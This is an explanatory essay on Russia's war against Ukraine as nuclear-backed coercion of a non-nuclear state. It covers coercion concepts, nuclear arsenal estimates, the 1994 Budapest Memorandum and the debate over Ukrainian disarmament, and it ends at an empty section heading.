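# Russia's war on Ukraine as nuclear-backed coercion of a non-nuclear state

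## What is nuclear-backed coercion, and how did Ukraine come to face it?

Nuclear-backed coercion is the use of nuclear threats to influence what other states do, in this case during a conventional war. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons of its own, although Soviet ones were based there until the 1990s. Russia has fought with infantry, armour, missiles and drones, and as of early December 2026 it had not used a nuclear weapon. But President Vladimir Putin and his officials have often spoken of nuclear use, mostly to audiences outside Ukraine.

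Those listeners are Ukraine's patrons, the stronger states that arm it: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and other members of NATO, the alliance of North American and European countries that have promised to defend one another. No treaty obliges any of them to fight for Ukraine, but they could change the course of the war by sending their own troops or more and better weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimate, that Russia signals mainly to deter the United States and NATO from interfering militarily in Ukraine.

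Williams, Hartigan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Deter and Divide*, published while they were at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They compiled a data set of Russian nuclear statements and moves, and the Western replies, from the first 18 months of the invasion. Early Russian threats concerned direct NATO intervention. As the war went on, the threats shifted towards Western military aid, and Russia also tried to deter attacks on Crimea and on its own territory. Williams and colleagues caution that nobody can establish Putin's intentions for certain from his rhetoric.

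### The terms

Coercion means using threats or limited force to change what another state chooses to do. Russia used coercion in late 2021, when it massed troops near Ukraine and demanded that NATO stop expanding. Taking territory by force is different, because Russian infantry can capture a village without any decision from Kyiv.

Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is threatening harm so that another state does not start doing something. In November 2026, Putin told American envoys that Russia would treat any foreign peacekeepers in Ukraine as a "legitimate target", the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported. No such force had deployed, and he wanted to prevent one from doing so. Compellence is threatening harm so that another state stops, undoes or gives up something. At the same meeting, Putin still demanded control of the Ukrainian regions that Russia claims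 to have annexed, parts of which Ukraine still defends, as a condition for ending the war.

Whether a threat is deterrence or compellence depends on what the other side is already doing. If Russia warns one of Ukraine's patrons the day before that patron sends a new type of missile, the warning is deterrence. If the missiles have been arriving for a month, the same warning is compellence, because Russia can only demand that the deliveries stop. Much of the war's nuclear talk is close to the boundary between the two, since the patrons were already arming Ukraine when Russia told them not to.

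Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's threat to fight on behalf of another state. The United States extends it to NATO members such as Ukraine's neighbour Poland, but has never extended it to Ukraine.

The difference between a security assurance and a security guarantee matters a great deal in this war. An assurance is a political promise to respect or support a state, with no duty to fight for it. Ukraine received assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. A guarantee is a commitment to defend a state if it is attacked. Finland, which also borders Russia, obtained one by joining NATO in 2023, during the full-scale war.

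A red line is an action that a state says or implies it will answer with escalation. Escalation is an increase in a war's violence or its spread to new weapons, places or participants. In the autumn of 2022, Russian officials hinted that Russia might use nuclear weapons to defend the Ukrainian land it had just annexed, which made attacking that land a red line. The exact limits of this red line were uncertain. Russia's nuclear doctrine, its published statement of when it might use nuclear weapons, refers to attacks on the "territories of the Russian Federation", and Kristensen and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Russian leaders count the annexed regions among them.

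A nuclear signal is a statement, exercise, deployment or change of doctrine that refers to possible nuclear use. Putin sent one three days into the invasion by ordering Russia's deterrence forces onto "high combat alert".

### Russia, Ukraine and the patrons

Russia uses conventional force against Ukraine but directs its nuclear threats chiefly at the states that support Ukraine, so that Ukraine has to fight with less help than it might otherwise get. This differs from the textbook case of nuclear deterrence, in which two nuclear-armed states threaten each other.

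Williams and colleagues record that Western leaders backing Ukraine warned Russia, in public and in private, of severe consequences if it used a nuclear weapon, but that the United States and NATO did not specify what those consequences would be. Indian officials, and later Chinese ones, also put pressure on Moscow by publicly opposing nuclear use in the autumn of 2022.

Ukraine cannot make nuclear threats, but it can hurt Russia by conventional means, on the battlefield and with strikes deep inside Russia. This gives Russia a second reason to put pressure on Ukraine's patrons. Russia may hope to frighten a patron such as the United States into restraining Ukraine. Williams and colleagues think Russian officials may have been attempting this in September 2022, when Ukrainian troops were advancing and Moscow stepped up its warnings.

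Russia, Ukraine and Ukraine's patrons each control different decisions. Kristensen and colleagues report that only three Russians are thought to have the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch: Putin, Defence Minister Andrey Belousov and Chief of the General Staff Valery Gerasimov. An order from Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. Ukraine's government decides whether to go on fighting and what, if anything, to concede, but it depends on its patrons for weapons it does not make itself. A patron decides whether to deliver a weapon, and may then decide where Ukraine can fire it. Strike permission is a patron's consent to the use of its weapons against given targets, above all inside Russia.

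The patrons are also many governments, with different arsenals, voters and distances from the Russian border. Russia may need to frighten only the one that makes a particular missile, or to set the cautious governments against the bolder ones. Williams and colleagues list dividing NATO among the possible purposes of the signals.

Ukraine's patrons spend money and give up arms from their own stocks, but Ukraine bears most of the consequences when a patron withholds a weapon for fear of escalation. The patron's people are a little safer, or at least its leaders believe so, while Ukrainian soldiers fight without the weapon and Ukraine loses lives and land. If the patron sends the weapon and Russia escalates, it would most likely do so in Ukraine, though the patron may suffer as well.

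Decisions made abroad can directly affect Ukrainian troops at the front. In November 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy complained of new restrictions on Starshield, a satellite internet service that Ukrainian front-line units rely on for communications. According to CNA, he said the restrictions made it harder to intercept Russia's jet-powered drones and that more Ukrainians were dying as a result. CNA gives no reason for the restrictions, and fear of escalation may have had nothing to do with them, so the case is evidence only about who suffers when outside support shrinks.

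### The arsenals

Three of Ukraine's patrons have nuclear weapons. The estimates below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. A military stockpile consists of the warheads that armed forces could use, including stored warheads that would need some preparation, but not retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. A tactical nuclear weapon is meant for battlefield or regional use and falls outside the limits on long-range strategic arms.

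| State | Military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Tactical warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 1,794 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 200 |
| France | 290 | 280 | none listed |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | none listed |

Russia and the United States have fairly similar total numbers of nuclear warheads, and together they hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable ones. But Russia has roughly nine times as many tactical weapons as the United States. In 2022, Western governments worried most about these weapons, fearing that Russia might use one to avert a rout in Ukraine. Russia is thought to store its tactical warheads separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. The United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 of its tactical bombs at air bases in Europe.

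None of these figures is an official count. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put the Russian total at about 4,600 in March 2026, with up to 2,000 warheads for regional use. Kristensen and Korda think the total is probably closer to 4,400. The tactical number is the least certain because most of the launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so counting launchers gives little idea of how many nuclear warheads are assigned to them.

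Outsiders will probably know less about nuclear arsenals in future. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Russia had already stopped supplying data under it. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's warheads and ended publication of their number.

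### From independence to the talks of 2026

- 1991: Ukraine's parliament declared independence from the Soviet Union in August, and voters confirmed the decision in a referendum in December. Soviet nuclear weapons remained in the country.

- 1994: On 5 December, in Budapest, Ukraine signed the memorandum in which Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances in connection with its giving up those weapons.

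- 2014: The previous winter, Putin had pressed Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, to drop a partnership with the European Union in exchange for $15 billion and cheaper energy. Protests drove Yanukovych out of the country in February. Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms then seized Crimea, which Russia annexed, and Moscow gave military support to separatists in Donbas, the eastern area made up of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. From 2015 the front in Donbas hardly moved, while Ukraine's army and its ties with the West grew stronger.

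- December 2021: Russia sent draft agreements to the United States and NATO. As ABC News' *Russia dusts off its prewar demands* (2026) recounts, it wanted a pledge that Ukraine would never join the alliance, no Western weapons or military activity in Ukraine, and no NATO troops in places where the alliance had none in 1997. NATO's members refused.

- February 2022: Russia invaded from several directions. It planned to topple Zelenskyy's government within 72 hours, according to Williams and colleagues, and failed. By the summer its forces had withdrawn from around Kyiv and were grinding forward in Donbas.

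- Autumn 2022: Ukrainian counteroffensives in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions threw the Russian army back, and fear of nuclear use reached its height. Williams and colleagues find that Russia's nuclear signalling was more intense in October 2022 than at any other time in the 18 months they studied. President Joe Biden spoke that month of the "prospect of Armageddon".

- November 2024: Biden gave Ukraine permission to fire American long-range missiles at targets inside Russia, which it had sought for many months. Ukraine used the permission within days. In the same week Russia issued a revised nuclear doctrine that appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

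- 2025: Donald Trump, back in the White House, opened negotiations with both sides on ending the war, and met Putin in Alaska in August.

- 2026: In November Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, mediated talks in Abu Dhabi and went on to the Kremlin. Putin then discussed the war with Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen. ABC News reports that Russia was using an American offer to discuss European security to bring back its demands of December 2021. By 4 December the parties had reached no settlement.

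Russia held about 19 per cent of Ukraine, including Crimea, at the start of December 2026, according to the news agency AFP's analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group (Arab News, *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*). Russian forces had gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, after taking hundreds of square kilometres a month in 2024 and 2025. They were trying to capture Dobropillia, a small town in the west of the Donetsk region, but Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reported no breakthrough, and Ukraine still held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk.

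## What did the Budapest Memorandum promise, and could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in Ukraine. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) lists 176 intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos in southern and western Ukraine (46 SS-24s with ten warheads each and 130 older SS-19s with six each), 44 long-range bombers that could launch nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,500 tactical warheads. The missiles and bombers, which the Soviet Union had built to hit the United States, accounted for about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Steven Pifer helped negotiate the removal of these strategic weapons as an American diplomat, so his history is partly a defence of his own work.

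### Custody without launch codes

Ukraine could not simply fire these weapons. The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, on 25 December 1991. Five days later the former Soviet republics agreed that before using any of the strategic weapons, Yeltsin would need the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the three other republics that had them on their territory. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, got a hotline for these consultations. He also asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button" that would physically stop a launch, but this proved infeasible.

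Kravchuk could probably have prevented a launch, but he could not have ordered one, because only Yeltsin had the briefcase and the code that unlocked the launch system. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) discuss Kravchuk's power with Mariana Budjeryn, a Harvard researcher whose book *Inheriting the Bomb* they regard as the fullest account of Ukraine's disarmament. According to Budjeryn, Kravchuk shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile force in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was to ignore any launch order from Moscow that came without Kravchuk's code. The arrangement depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, and no crisis ever tested it.

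American officials assumed until the autumn of 1993 that Russian troops guarded the warheads stored in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials then told them that the only Russian forces left in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet, which had nothing to do with strategic weapons. Russian officials confirmed this and, according to Pifer, did not seem particularly worried. They had served with the Ukrainian officers and trusted them, though they had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow kept control of three central storage sites, but she has since withdrawn the claim because a former missile commander's memoir describes how Ukraine's armed forces absorbed the sites in 1992. She thinks the correction shows that Ukraine had more control over events than historians had recognised, but does not change its reasons for disarming.

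It is harder to judge whether Ukraine could have used the tactical weapons. Some of them may have lacked the electronic code locks that prevent unauthorised use. Polina Sinovets, who has edited a history of Ukraine's nuclear policy, cites a Russian general's statement that his country's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with such locks until 1993. If Ukraine ever had weapons it could have used without Moscow's help, they were probably these, but it had them for only a few months. Early in 1992 Kravchuk suspended their transfer to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them. Russian officials threatened that any weapons left behind "may be destroyed at their current locations", as Pifer and colleagues report. The transfers soon resumed. In Washington in May, Kravchuk told reporters that about half the warheads had gone. The next day he said they had all gone, apart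 from those of the Black Sea Fleet, whose ownership Russia and Ukraine disputed.

### What a Ukrainian arsenal would have needed

Shortly after independence, senior officers of the missile force spent a day working out with foreign and defence ministry officials what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukrainian factories had produced 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, including the SS-24s, and American officials thought Ukraine might be technically able to gain launch control on its own.

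But the warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, and many would reach the end of it before 2000. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes the explosion more powerful, decays and needs regular replacement. Ukraine had no test site and no Soviet test data to judge whether an ageing or rebuilt warhead would work. It mined uranium but could neither enrich it nor extract plutonium from spent fuel, so its only source of bomb material was the old warheads. Budjeryn found that Ukraine's efforts to change this went no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant.

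Ukraine would therefore have had less than a decade to build a warhead industry. Pifer estimates that this would have cost billions of dollars, if not tens of billions, at a time when the economy was collapsing. The government never publicised the officials' discouraging review, perhaps because it would have weakened Ukraine's negotiating position.

The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, which draws on American, British, German and United Nations archives, disputes that Ukraine lacked the technical means to operate the weapons. It may well be right about firing them, since the Americans did not rule that out. Replacing the warheads a few years later would have been much harder.

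### From guarantees to assurances

In July 1990, four years after the Chornobyl reactor disaster, Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, declared that the republic would not accept, produce or buy nuclear weapons. The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 made Ukrainian leaders more cautious. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair 1993) recounts that the plotters sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to threaten that the army would move in unless Ukraine's leaders obeyed the new regime. Quarrels with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet followed. Ukraine's government still intended to disarm, but it wanted payment and protection in return.

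The United States wanted the weapons gone as soon as possible. Some officials under President George H. W. Bush saw merit in a nuclear Ukraine as a hedge against a resurgent Russia, but Secretary of State James Baker insisted that only one nuclear power should emerge from the Soviet collapse, and none of them openly challenged him. In May 1992 Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a party to START I, the American-Soviet treaty reducing strategic arms, and committed it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear state.

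When Ukrainian diplomats asked for security guarantees, Baker feared other former Soviet republics would demand the same. One of his officials, James Timbie, suggested collecting promises the United States had already made. It had said it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, with some exceptions. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration by Western and Communist governments on security in Europe, it had promised to respect the other signatories' borders and refrain from using force against them. Baker accepted the package because it contained no new obligation.

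Neither Bush nor his successor, Bill Clinton, wanted a treaty that would need Senate approval. State Department lawyers kept the language political, and American officials spoke only of "assurances", never of "guarantees". Ukrainian diplomats tried in 1992 and 1993 to obtain a robust and legally binding American commitment, as shown by Ukrainian documents introduced in *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018). In July 1993 Deputy Foreign Minister Borys Tarasyuk proposed a treaty on security guarantees, and the Americans flatly opposed it. Strobe Talbott, who led much of the negotiation for Clinton, later admitted that Washington "shut down" Kravchuk's pleas for real guarantees, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023). Kravchuk told the Georgian leader Eduard Shevardnadze in April 1993 that the Americans were "even worse" than the Russians because "they do not listen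 to our arguments", as The National Interest reports.

Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "assurance" and "guarantee". In January 1994 American officials therefore read a statement into the negotiating record that "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts of that month's agreement meant "assurance" in the English sense. Both delegations agreed. Ukraine's negotiators thus knew they were getting assurances, but the Ukrainian title of the Budapest Memorandum still contains the word "guarantees".

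### What Ukraine got in exchange

Russia and Ukraine nearly reached a settlement by themselves. Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993, but it collapsed almost at once, partly because a Ukrainian adviser had reportedly crossed out the word "all" in the promise to transfer all nuclear weapons. In November the Rada approved START I on conditions that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of its strategic warheads. The United States rejected these conditions and became more involved in the talks.

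Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Kravchuk was having second thoughts two evenings earlier, when Clinton stopped in Kyiv. Clinton warned him that backing out would risk major damage to relations with the United States, and Kravchuk agreed to go ahead.

Under the Trilateral Statement, Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling and join the NPT. It would receive several things in return:

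- Fuel. Russia would supply rods for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, containing low-enriched uranium equivalent to the bomb-grade uranium in the strategic warheads. The first 100 tons of this uranium were due within ten months, during which Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million so that production of the rods could start.

- Money. The United States committed at least $175 million from the Nunn-Lugar programme, its fund for dismantling former Soviet weapons. A White House fact sheet of June 1996, reproduced with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), puts the amount set aside for Ukraine by then at almost $400 million.

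- Debt relief. Russia would also compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical weapons removed in 1992, by writing off part of what Ukraine owed for energy. Yeltsin made this promise in a private letter, because his government feared similar claims from other former Soviet republics.

- Security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, once Ukraine had joined the NPT.

Kravchuk also wrote a private letter promising to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he preferred to hide from his domestic critics. Ukraine met the deadline. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) concludes from declassified American documents that the exchange was very much in Ukraine's interest, because Ukraine gave up deteriorating warheads for fuel that would generate electricity for a decade. That is a fair judgment of the deal's economic terms,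 but the value of the security assurances depends on what they obliged anyone to do.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Leonid Kuchma, who had succeeded Kravchuk, signed the memorandum in Budapest on 5 December 1994 with Yeltsin, Clinton and the British prime minister, John Major. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) contains six numbered paragraphs.

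| Paragraph | What it requires | Who must do it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia, Britain and the United States | At all times |
| 2 | Refrain from threatening or using force against Ukraine's territory or independence, and never use weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter | Russia, Britain and the United States | At all times |
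| 3 | Refrain from economic coercion aimed at making Ukraine's exercise of its sovereign rights serve their own interests | Russia, Britain and the United States | At all times |
| 4 | Seek immediate UN Security Council action to assist Ukraine | Russia, Britain and the United States | If Ukraine is a victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used" |
| 5 | Refrain from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine | Russia, Britain and the United States | Unless Ukraine attacks them, their territories, their forces or their allies in association or alliance with a nuclear-armed state |
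| 6 | Consult one another | All four signatories | If a situation raises a question about these commitments |

Most of these are promises of restraint. Britain and the United States keep them by not attacking Ukraine, coercing it economically or taking its territory. If Russia breaks one, the other signatories have not broken theirs, and the memorandum's first three paragraphs do not require them to respond.

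Paragraph 4 calls for action only in response to aggression with nuclear weapons or the threat of it. An invasion with tanks and conventional missiles does not trigger it, although nuclear threats made during such an invasion arguably would. Even then, the duty is only to "seek" action from the Security Council, where Russia is one of five permanent members and can veto any substantive resolution. If Russia attacked Ukraine, Britain and the United States could fulfil this duty and Russia could still block the result.

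Consultation under paragraph 6 has a much lower threshold, because any dispute about the commitments is enough. But the paragraph sets no deadline or meeting place, and it does not require the signatories to agree on anything.

The exception in paragraph 5 is poorly suited to Ukraine's situation. Like the standard American promise to non-nuclear members of the NPT, it excludes a country that joins a nuclear-armed state in an attack. But a non-nuclear state fighting Russia would naturally seek help from the United States, Britain or France. Russia could then claim that Ukraine was attacking it in association with a nuclear power, so the promise no longer applied. The memorandum does not specify whether striking back in self-defence counts as an attack.

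Ukrainian negotiators asked what the United States would do if Russia broke its word. American officials answered that the United States would act but would not send its own forces, according to CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), an essay from a Stanford University research centre. The two sides did not discuss particular steps because neither foresaw what Russia would do in 2014 and 2022. None of this went into the memorandum, so Ukraine had no written promise of weapons or sanctions.

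### Is it legally binding?

The American officials who drafted the assurances meant them as political commitments, but Ukraine has treated the memorandum as a treaty. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations on 2 October 2014, about half a year after Russia annexed Crimea, and the UN published it in its treaty series as number 52241.

Under the UN Charter, a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. But registration does not turn a political document into a treaty, because the UN Secretariat records the agreements that members submit without ruling on their legal nature.

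The wording partly supports each side. The signatories mostly "reaffirm" commitments made elsewhere, which fits the American view. Yet paragraph 2 contains an "obligation" to refrain from force, and the memorandum applies from the moment of signature, as a treaty might. The English text uses both "commitment" and "obligation", but the Russian and Ukrainian versions use a single word for both. All three versions are equally valid, so the careful English drafting does not settle whether the memorandum is legally binding.

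Whether the memorandum is legally binding matters less than it may seem. The UN Charter already barred Russia from using force against Ukraine, and Russia repeated its promises in a 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine, so its later attacks were unlawful either way. Even if every sentence of the memorandum were binding, the United States and Britain would have no duty to fight for Ukraine or to arm it. Washington refused to put the memorandum before the Senate, but ratification would have given a weak text more legal weight without adding a guarantee.

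### Should Ukraine have kept the weapons?

In the summer of 1993, while the negotiations were going badly, *Foreign Affairs* published two opposing articles on this question. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Mearsheimer (1993) argued that the United States should have encouraged Ukraine to build a nuclear force as soon as it became independent. John Mearsheimer is a realist in international relations, so he expects states to compete for security whatever their intentions. He wrote that great powers sharing a long, unprotected border often become rivals out of fear, and that Russia and Ukraine had such a border as well as a bad history. In his view, Ukraine could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces and no outside power would give it a meaningful guarantee, so nuclear weapons were the only reliable way to deter an attack.

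Mearsheimer thought that Ukraine would be in greater danger of war if it had to rely on a large conventional army, though he conceded that the spread of nuclear weapons can sometimes cause wars. He also thought that American pressure on Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons was pointless, and *The case for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent* forecast that Ukraine would keep them "come what may".

In *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Steven Miller (1993) rejected the arguments that Ukrainian nuclear weapons would make the region more stable and give Ukraine an ultimate guarantee against its much larger neighbour. He did not think these arguments trivial, but he questioned whether a deterrent that looked attractive in theory could work in Ukraine's case.

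Mearsheimer correctly predicted that nobody would offer Ukraine a real guarantee, and he took the danger of a Russian attack more seriously than most officials did at the time. But his forecast that Ukraine would refuse to disarm proved wrong within months. Later archival research also casts doubt on his assumptions that Ukrainian leaders valued the weapons chiefly as a deterrent and that Ukraine could have turned them into a dependable one.

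Sinovets and Budjeryn use Ukrainian and American archives and interviews to show that Kyiv came to claim rightful "ownership" of the weapons. American leaders read this claim as a desire to deter Russia. Ownership entitled Ukraine to compensation and to equal standing with Russia as an heir to the Soviet Union. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in early-1990s Kyiv of a major Russian war. However, in the discussion with Pifer and colleagues, Sinovets cites her own 2016 interview with Kravchuk to suggest that he had explored the possibility of a Ukrainian deterrent. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in the Rada, believed that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer.

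Whether a deterrent would have worked is a harder problem for Mearsheimer's case. The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee dismissed a nuclear-armed Ukraine as a fantasy, and the technical evidence mostly supports her if "nuclear-armed" means having a lasting, independent arsenal. Apart from the cost of replacing the warheads, the force would have been vulnerable from the start. CISAC points out that a Russian first strike could have destroyed the vast majority of the weapons in Ukraine, whereas Russia could have absorbed a Ukrainian strike and still devastated Ukraine. Moscow also knew exactly where the silos were. A few surviving Ukrainian warheads might have been enough to make Russia hesitate, since no leader would lightly risk losing a city, but in a crisis Ukraine would have been under pressure to fire its weapons before they were destroyed.

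Before any such force was ready, Ukraine would have had to seize launch control and build its own command system in plain view of Russia. Russia might not have waited for it to finish. CISAC suggests that war might well have broken out in 1994, with Ukraine fighting alone. Mearsheimer hoped that Washington would support the Ukrainian programme, which would have lowered this risk, but such support was not American policy after Baker won the argument in 1992.

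If Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost its growing partnerships with the United States, the European Union and NATO, American and European aid, and cheap loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A poor and isolated Ukraine would also have been easier for Russia to pressure by other means, though many Ukrainians might now accept those losses for a weapon that kept Russia out. Budjeryn warns that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would "not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". Current (2023) reports her conclusion that disarming was right for Ukraine as well as for the rest of the world. Her agreement with Pifer adds some support to that conclusion, because she had no part in the negotiations and worked from Ukrainian records as well as Western ones.

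Ukraine had custody of the warheads until 1996 and could have kept them longer while it bargained, as many deputies in the Rada wanted. "Fantasy" is therefore too strong a word if it means that Ukraine had no choices. CISAC argues that if Ukrainian officials had foreseen the Russian invasions, they would almost certainly have demanded firmer guarantees, which the United States and Britain were unwilling to give. The talks would then have deadlocked while Ukraine ran out of money and the warheads aged. Washington might eventually have offered more, such as a written promise to supply arms if Russia attacked. It might equally have joined Moscow in isolating Ukraine until Kyiv gave up the weapons.

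## Why did the assurances not protect Ukraine in 2014 and 2022?

On 4 March 2014, while Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms were taking control of Crimea, Putin told journalists that the soldiers were "local self-defence units", according to the transcript that Johnson's Russia List published as *Vladimir Putin answered journalists’ questions on the situation in Ukraine*. He said Russia was not considering making Crimea part of its territory. He also said the units now controlled dozens of air-defence systems and an area with 22,000 service members, "without a single gunshot".

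### The promises Russia broke

Russia broke its promise in the Budapest Memorandum not to use force against Ukraine's territory when it seized Crimea, and its promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it annexed the peninsula. The war in Donbas violated the same two promises. Pifer writes in *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, that Russia gave the separatists there leadership, money, heavy weapons and the support of regular army units.

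Pifer also counts a Russian trade embargo on Ukraine as a breach of the promise not to use economic coercion. Russia's gas policy is less clear-cut. In March 2014 the state company Gazprom was about to end Ukraine's gas discount. Putin called this purely commercial and pointed out that Ukraine owed Gazprom about $1.5 billion. The debt was real, but Russia had granted the discount as part of a political bargain while Yanukovych was in power and withdrew it once he had gone.

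Russia did not use nuclear weapons, so it kept the promise in paragraph 5. Events also did not clearly trigger paragraph 4, which concerns aggression involving nuclear weapons.

### A consultation without Russia

Ukraine invoked the duty to consult, and the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met the British foreign secretary, William Hague, and Ukraine's acting foreign minister, Andriy Deshchytsia, in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris but did not attend (Brookings, *Honoring Neither the Letter Nor the Law*). In his opening remarks, Kerry regretted that one member was missing and said he hoped to see him that afternoon (*Remarks With British Foreign Secretary William Hague*, 2014). According to The Sofia Globe's *US, UK, Ukraine urge direct Kyiv-Moscow talks* (2014), Kerry spoke privately with Lavrov and urged him to talk to Deshchytsia.

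The *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (UK government, 2014) called for direct talks between Russia and Ukraine and for international observers in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. It warned Russia of greater political and economic consequences but offered Ukraine no weapons. It also praised the new government in Kyiv for avoiding actions that might escalate the situation, so the US and UK were already worried about escalation at the first meeting.

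Britain and the United States had now done everything paragraph 6 required of them. Eleven days later, Crimea held its referendum on joining Russia, and Russia annexed it within days.

### Russia's reasons for not being bound

Russian officials gave several reasons why none of this violated the memorandum. When a Reuters journalist asked about it on 4 March, Putin called the change of power in Kyiv an unconstitutional coup. He added that if it was instead a revolution, as others told him, then a new state was emerging, and Russia had "signed no binding agreements" with it.

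Pifer replies that agreements are between states and outlast governments. Otherwise Russia would have to reconfirm every agreement with a country each time that country's government changed. Putin also contradicted his own reasoning at the same press conference by expecting the supposedly new state to pay its gas debts. By 1 April the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) was claiming that Russia "still observes" its obligations under the memorandum, which would make no sense if those obligations had lapsed with Yanukovych's fall.

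The ministry argued instead that Russia had never undertaken to force part of Ukraine to stay in the country against the will of the local population, and that 97 per cent of Crimean voters had chosen Russia. It therefore attributed Ukraine's loss of Crimea to "complicated internal processes". In Interfax's *Kyiv dismisses Moscow's statement that it did not violate 1994 Budapest Memorandum*, Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman Yevhen Perebyinis answers that this "doesn't hold water" in international law or in fact.

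In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and refrain from force. It was not asked to keep Ukraine united. The memorandum makes no exception for a referendum, let alone one held after Russian troops had taken over Ukrainian bases. Putin later admitted that the troops were Russian. The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin says he was prepared to raise nuclear alert during Crimea crisis* reports that in a March 2015 television documentary he described sending military intelligence special forces, marines and paratroopers to Crimea under cover of protecting Russian military facilities. He said their number never exceeded the 20,000 allowed by Russia's basing agreement with Ukraine, but permission to keep troops at a naval base did not allow them to capture Ukrainian bases.

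Russia also accused the West of violating the memorandum. In Interfax's *West actively encouraged Ukrainian coup, acted in breach of Budapest Memorandum* (2014), the Russian foreign ministry complains that the United States and the European Union repeatedly threatened Yanukovych's government with sanctions during the protests, and argues that this was economic coercion. The complaint has some substance, because the threats were meant to change how a sovereign government behaved. However, paragraph 3 prohibits only economic coercion designed to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to the interests of the state applying it. Western governments could reply that they were trying to stop a crackdown in which snipers killed more than a hundred people, according to the American deputy secretary of state (Blinken, 2015, *On Transatlantic Cooperation and the Crisis in Ukraine*). Even if the United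 States broke paragraph 3, that gave Russia no right to take Ukrainian land.

In January 2016 Lavrov went further and said the memorandum contained "only one obligation", not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Pifer called this "patently and absurdly false". Glenn Kates, of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, had pointed out in 2014 that the ban on conventional force was critical to the agreement, because giving up its nuclear weapons left Ukraine less able to deter an attack. Lavrov also contradicted his own ministry, which in an April 2014 statement had mentioned "all the other obligations" in the memorandum and dismissed them as copies of older principles.

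### Sanctions, vests and, eventually, missiles

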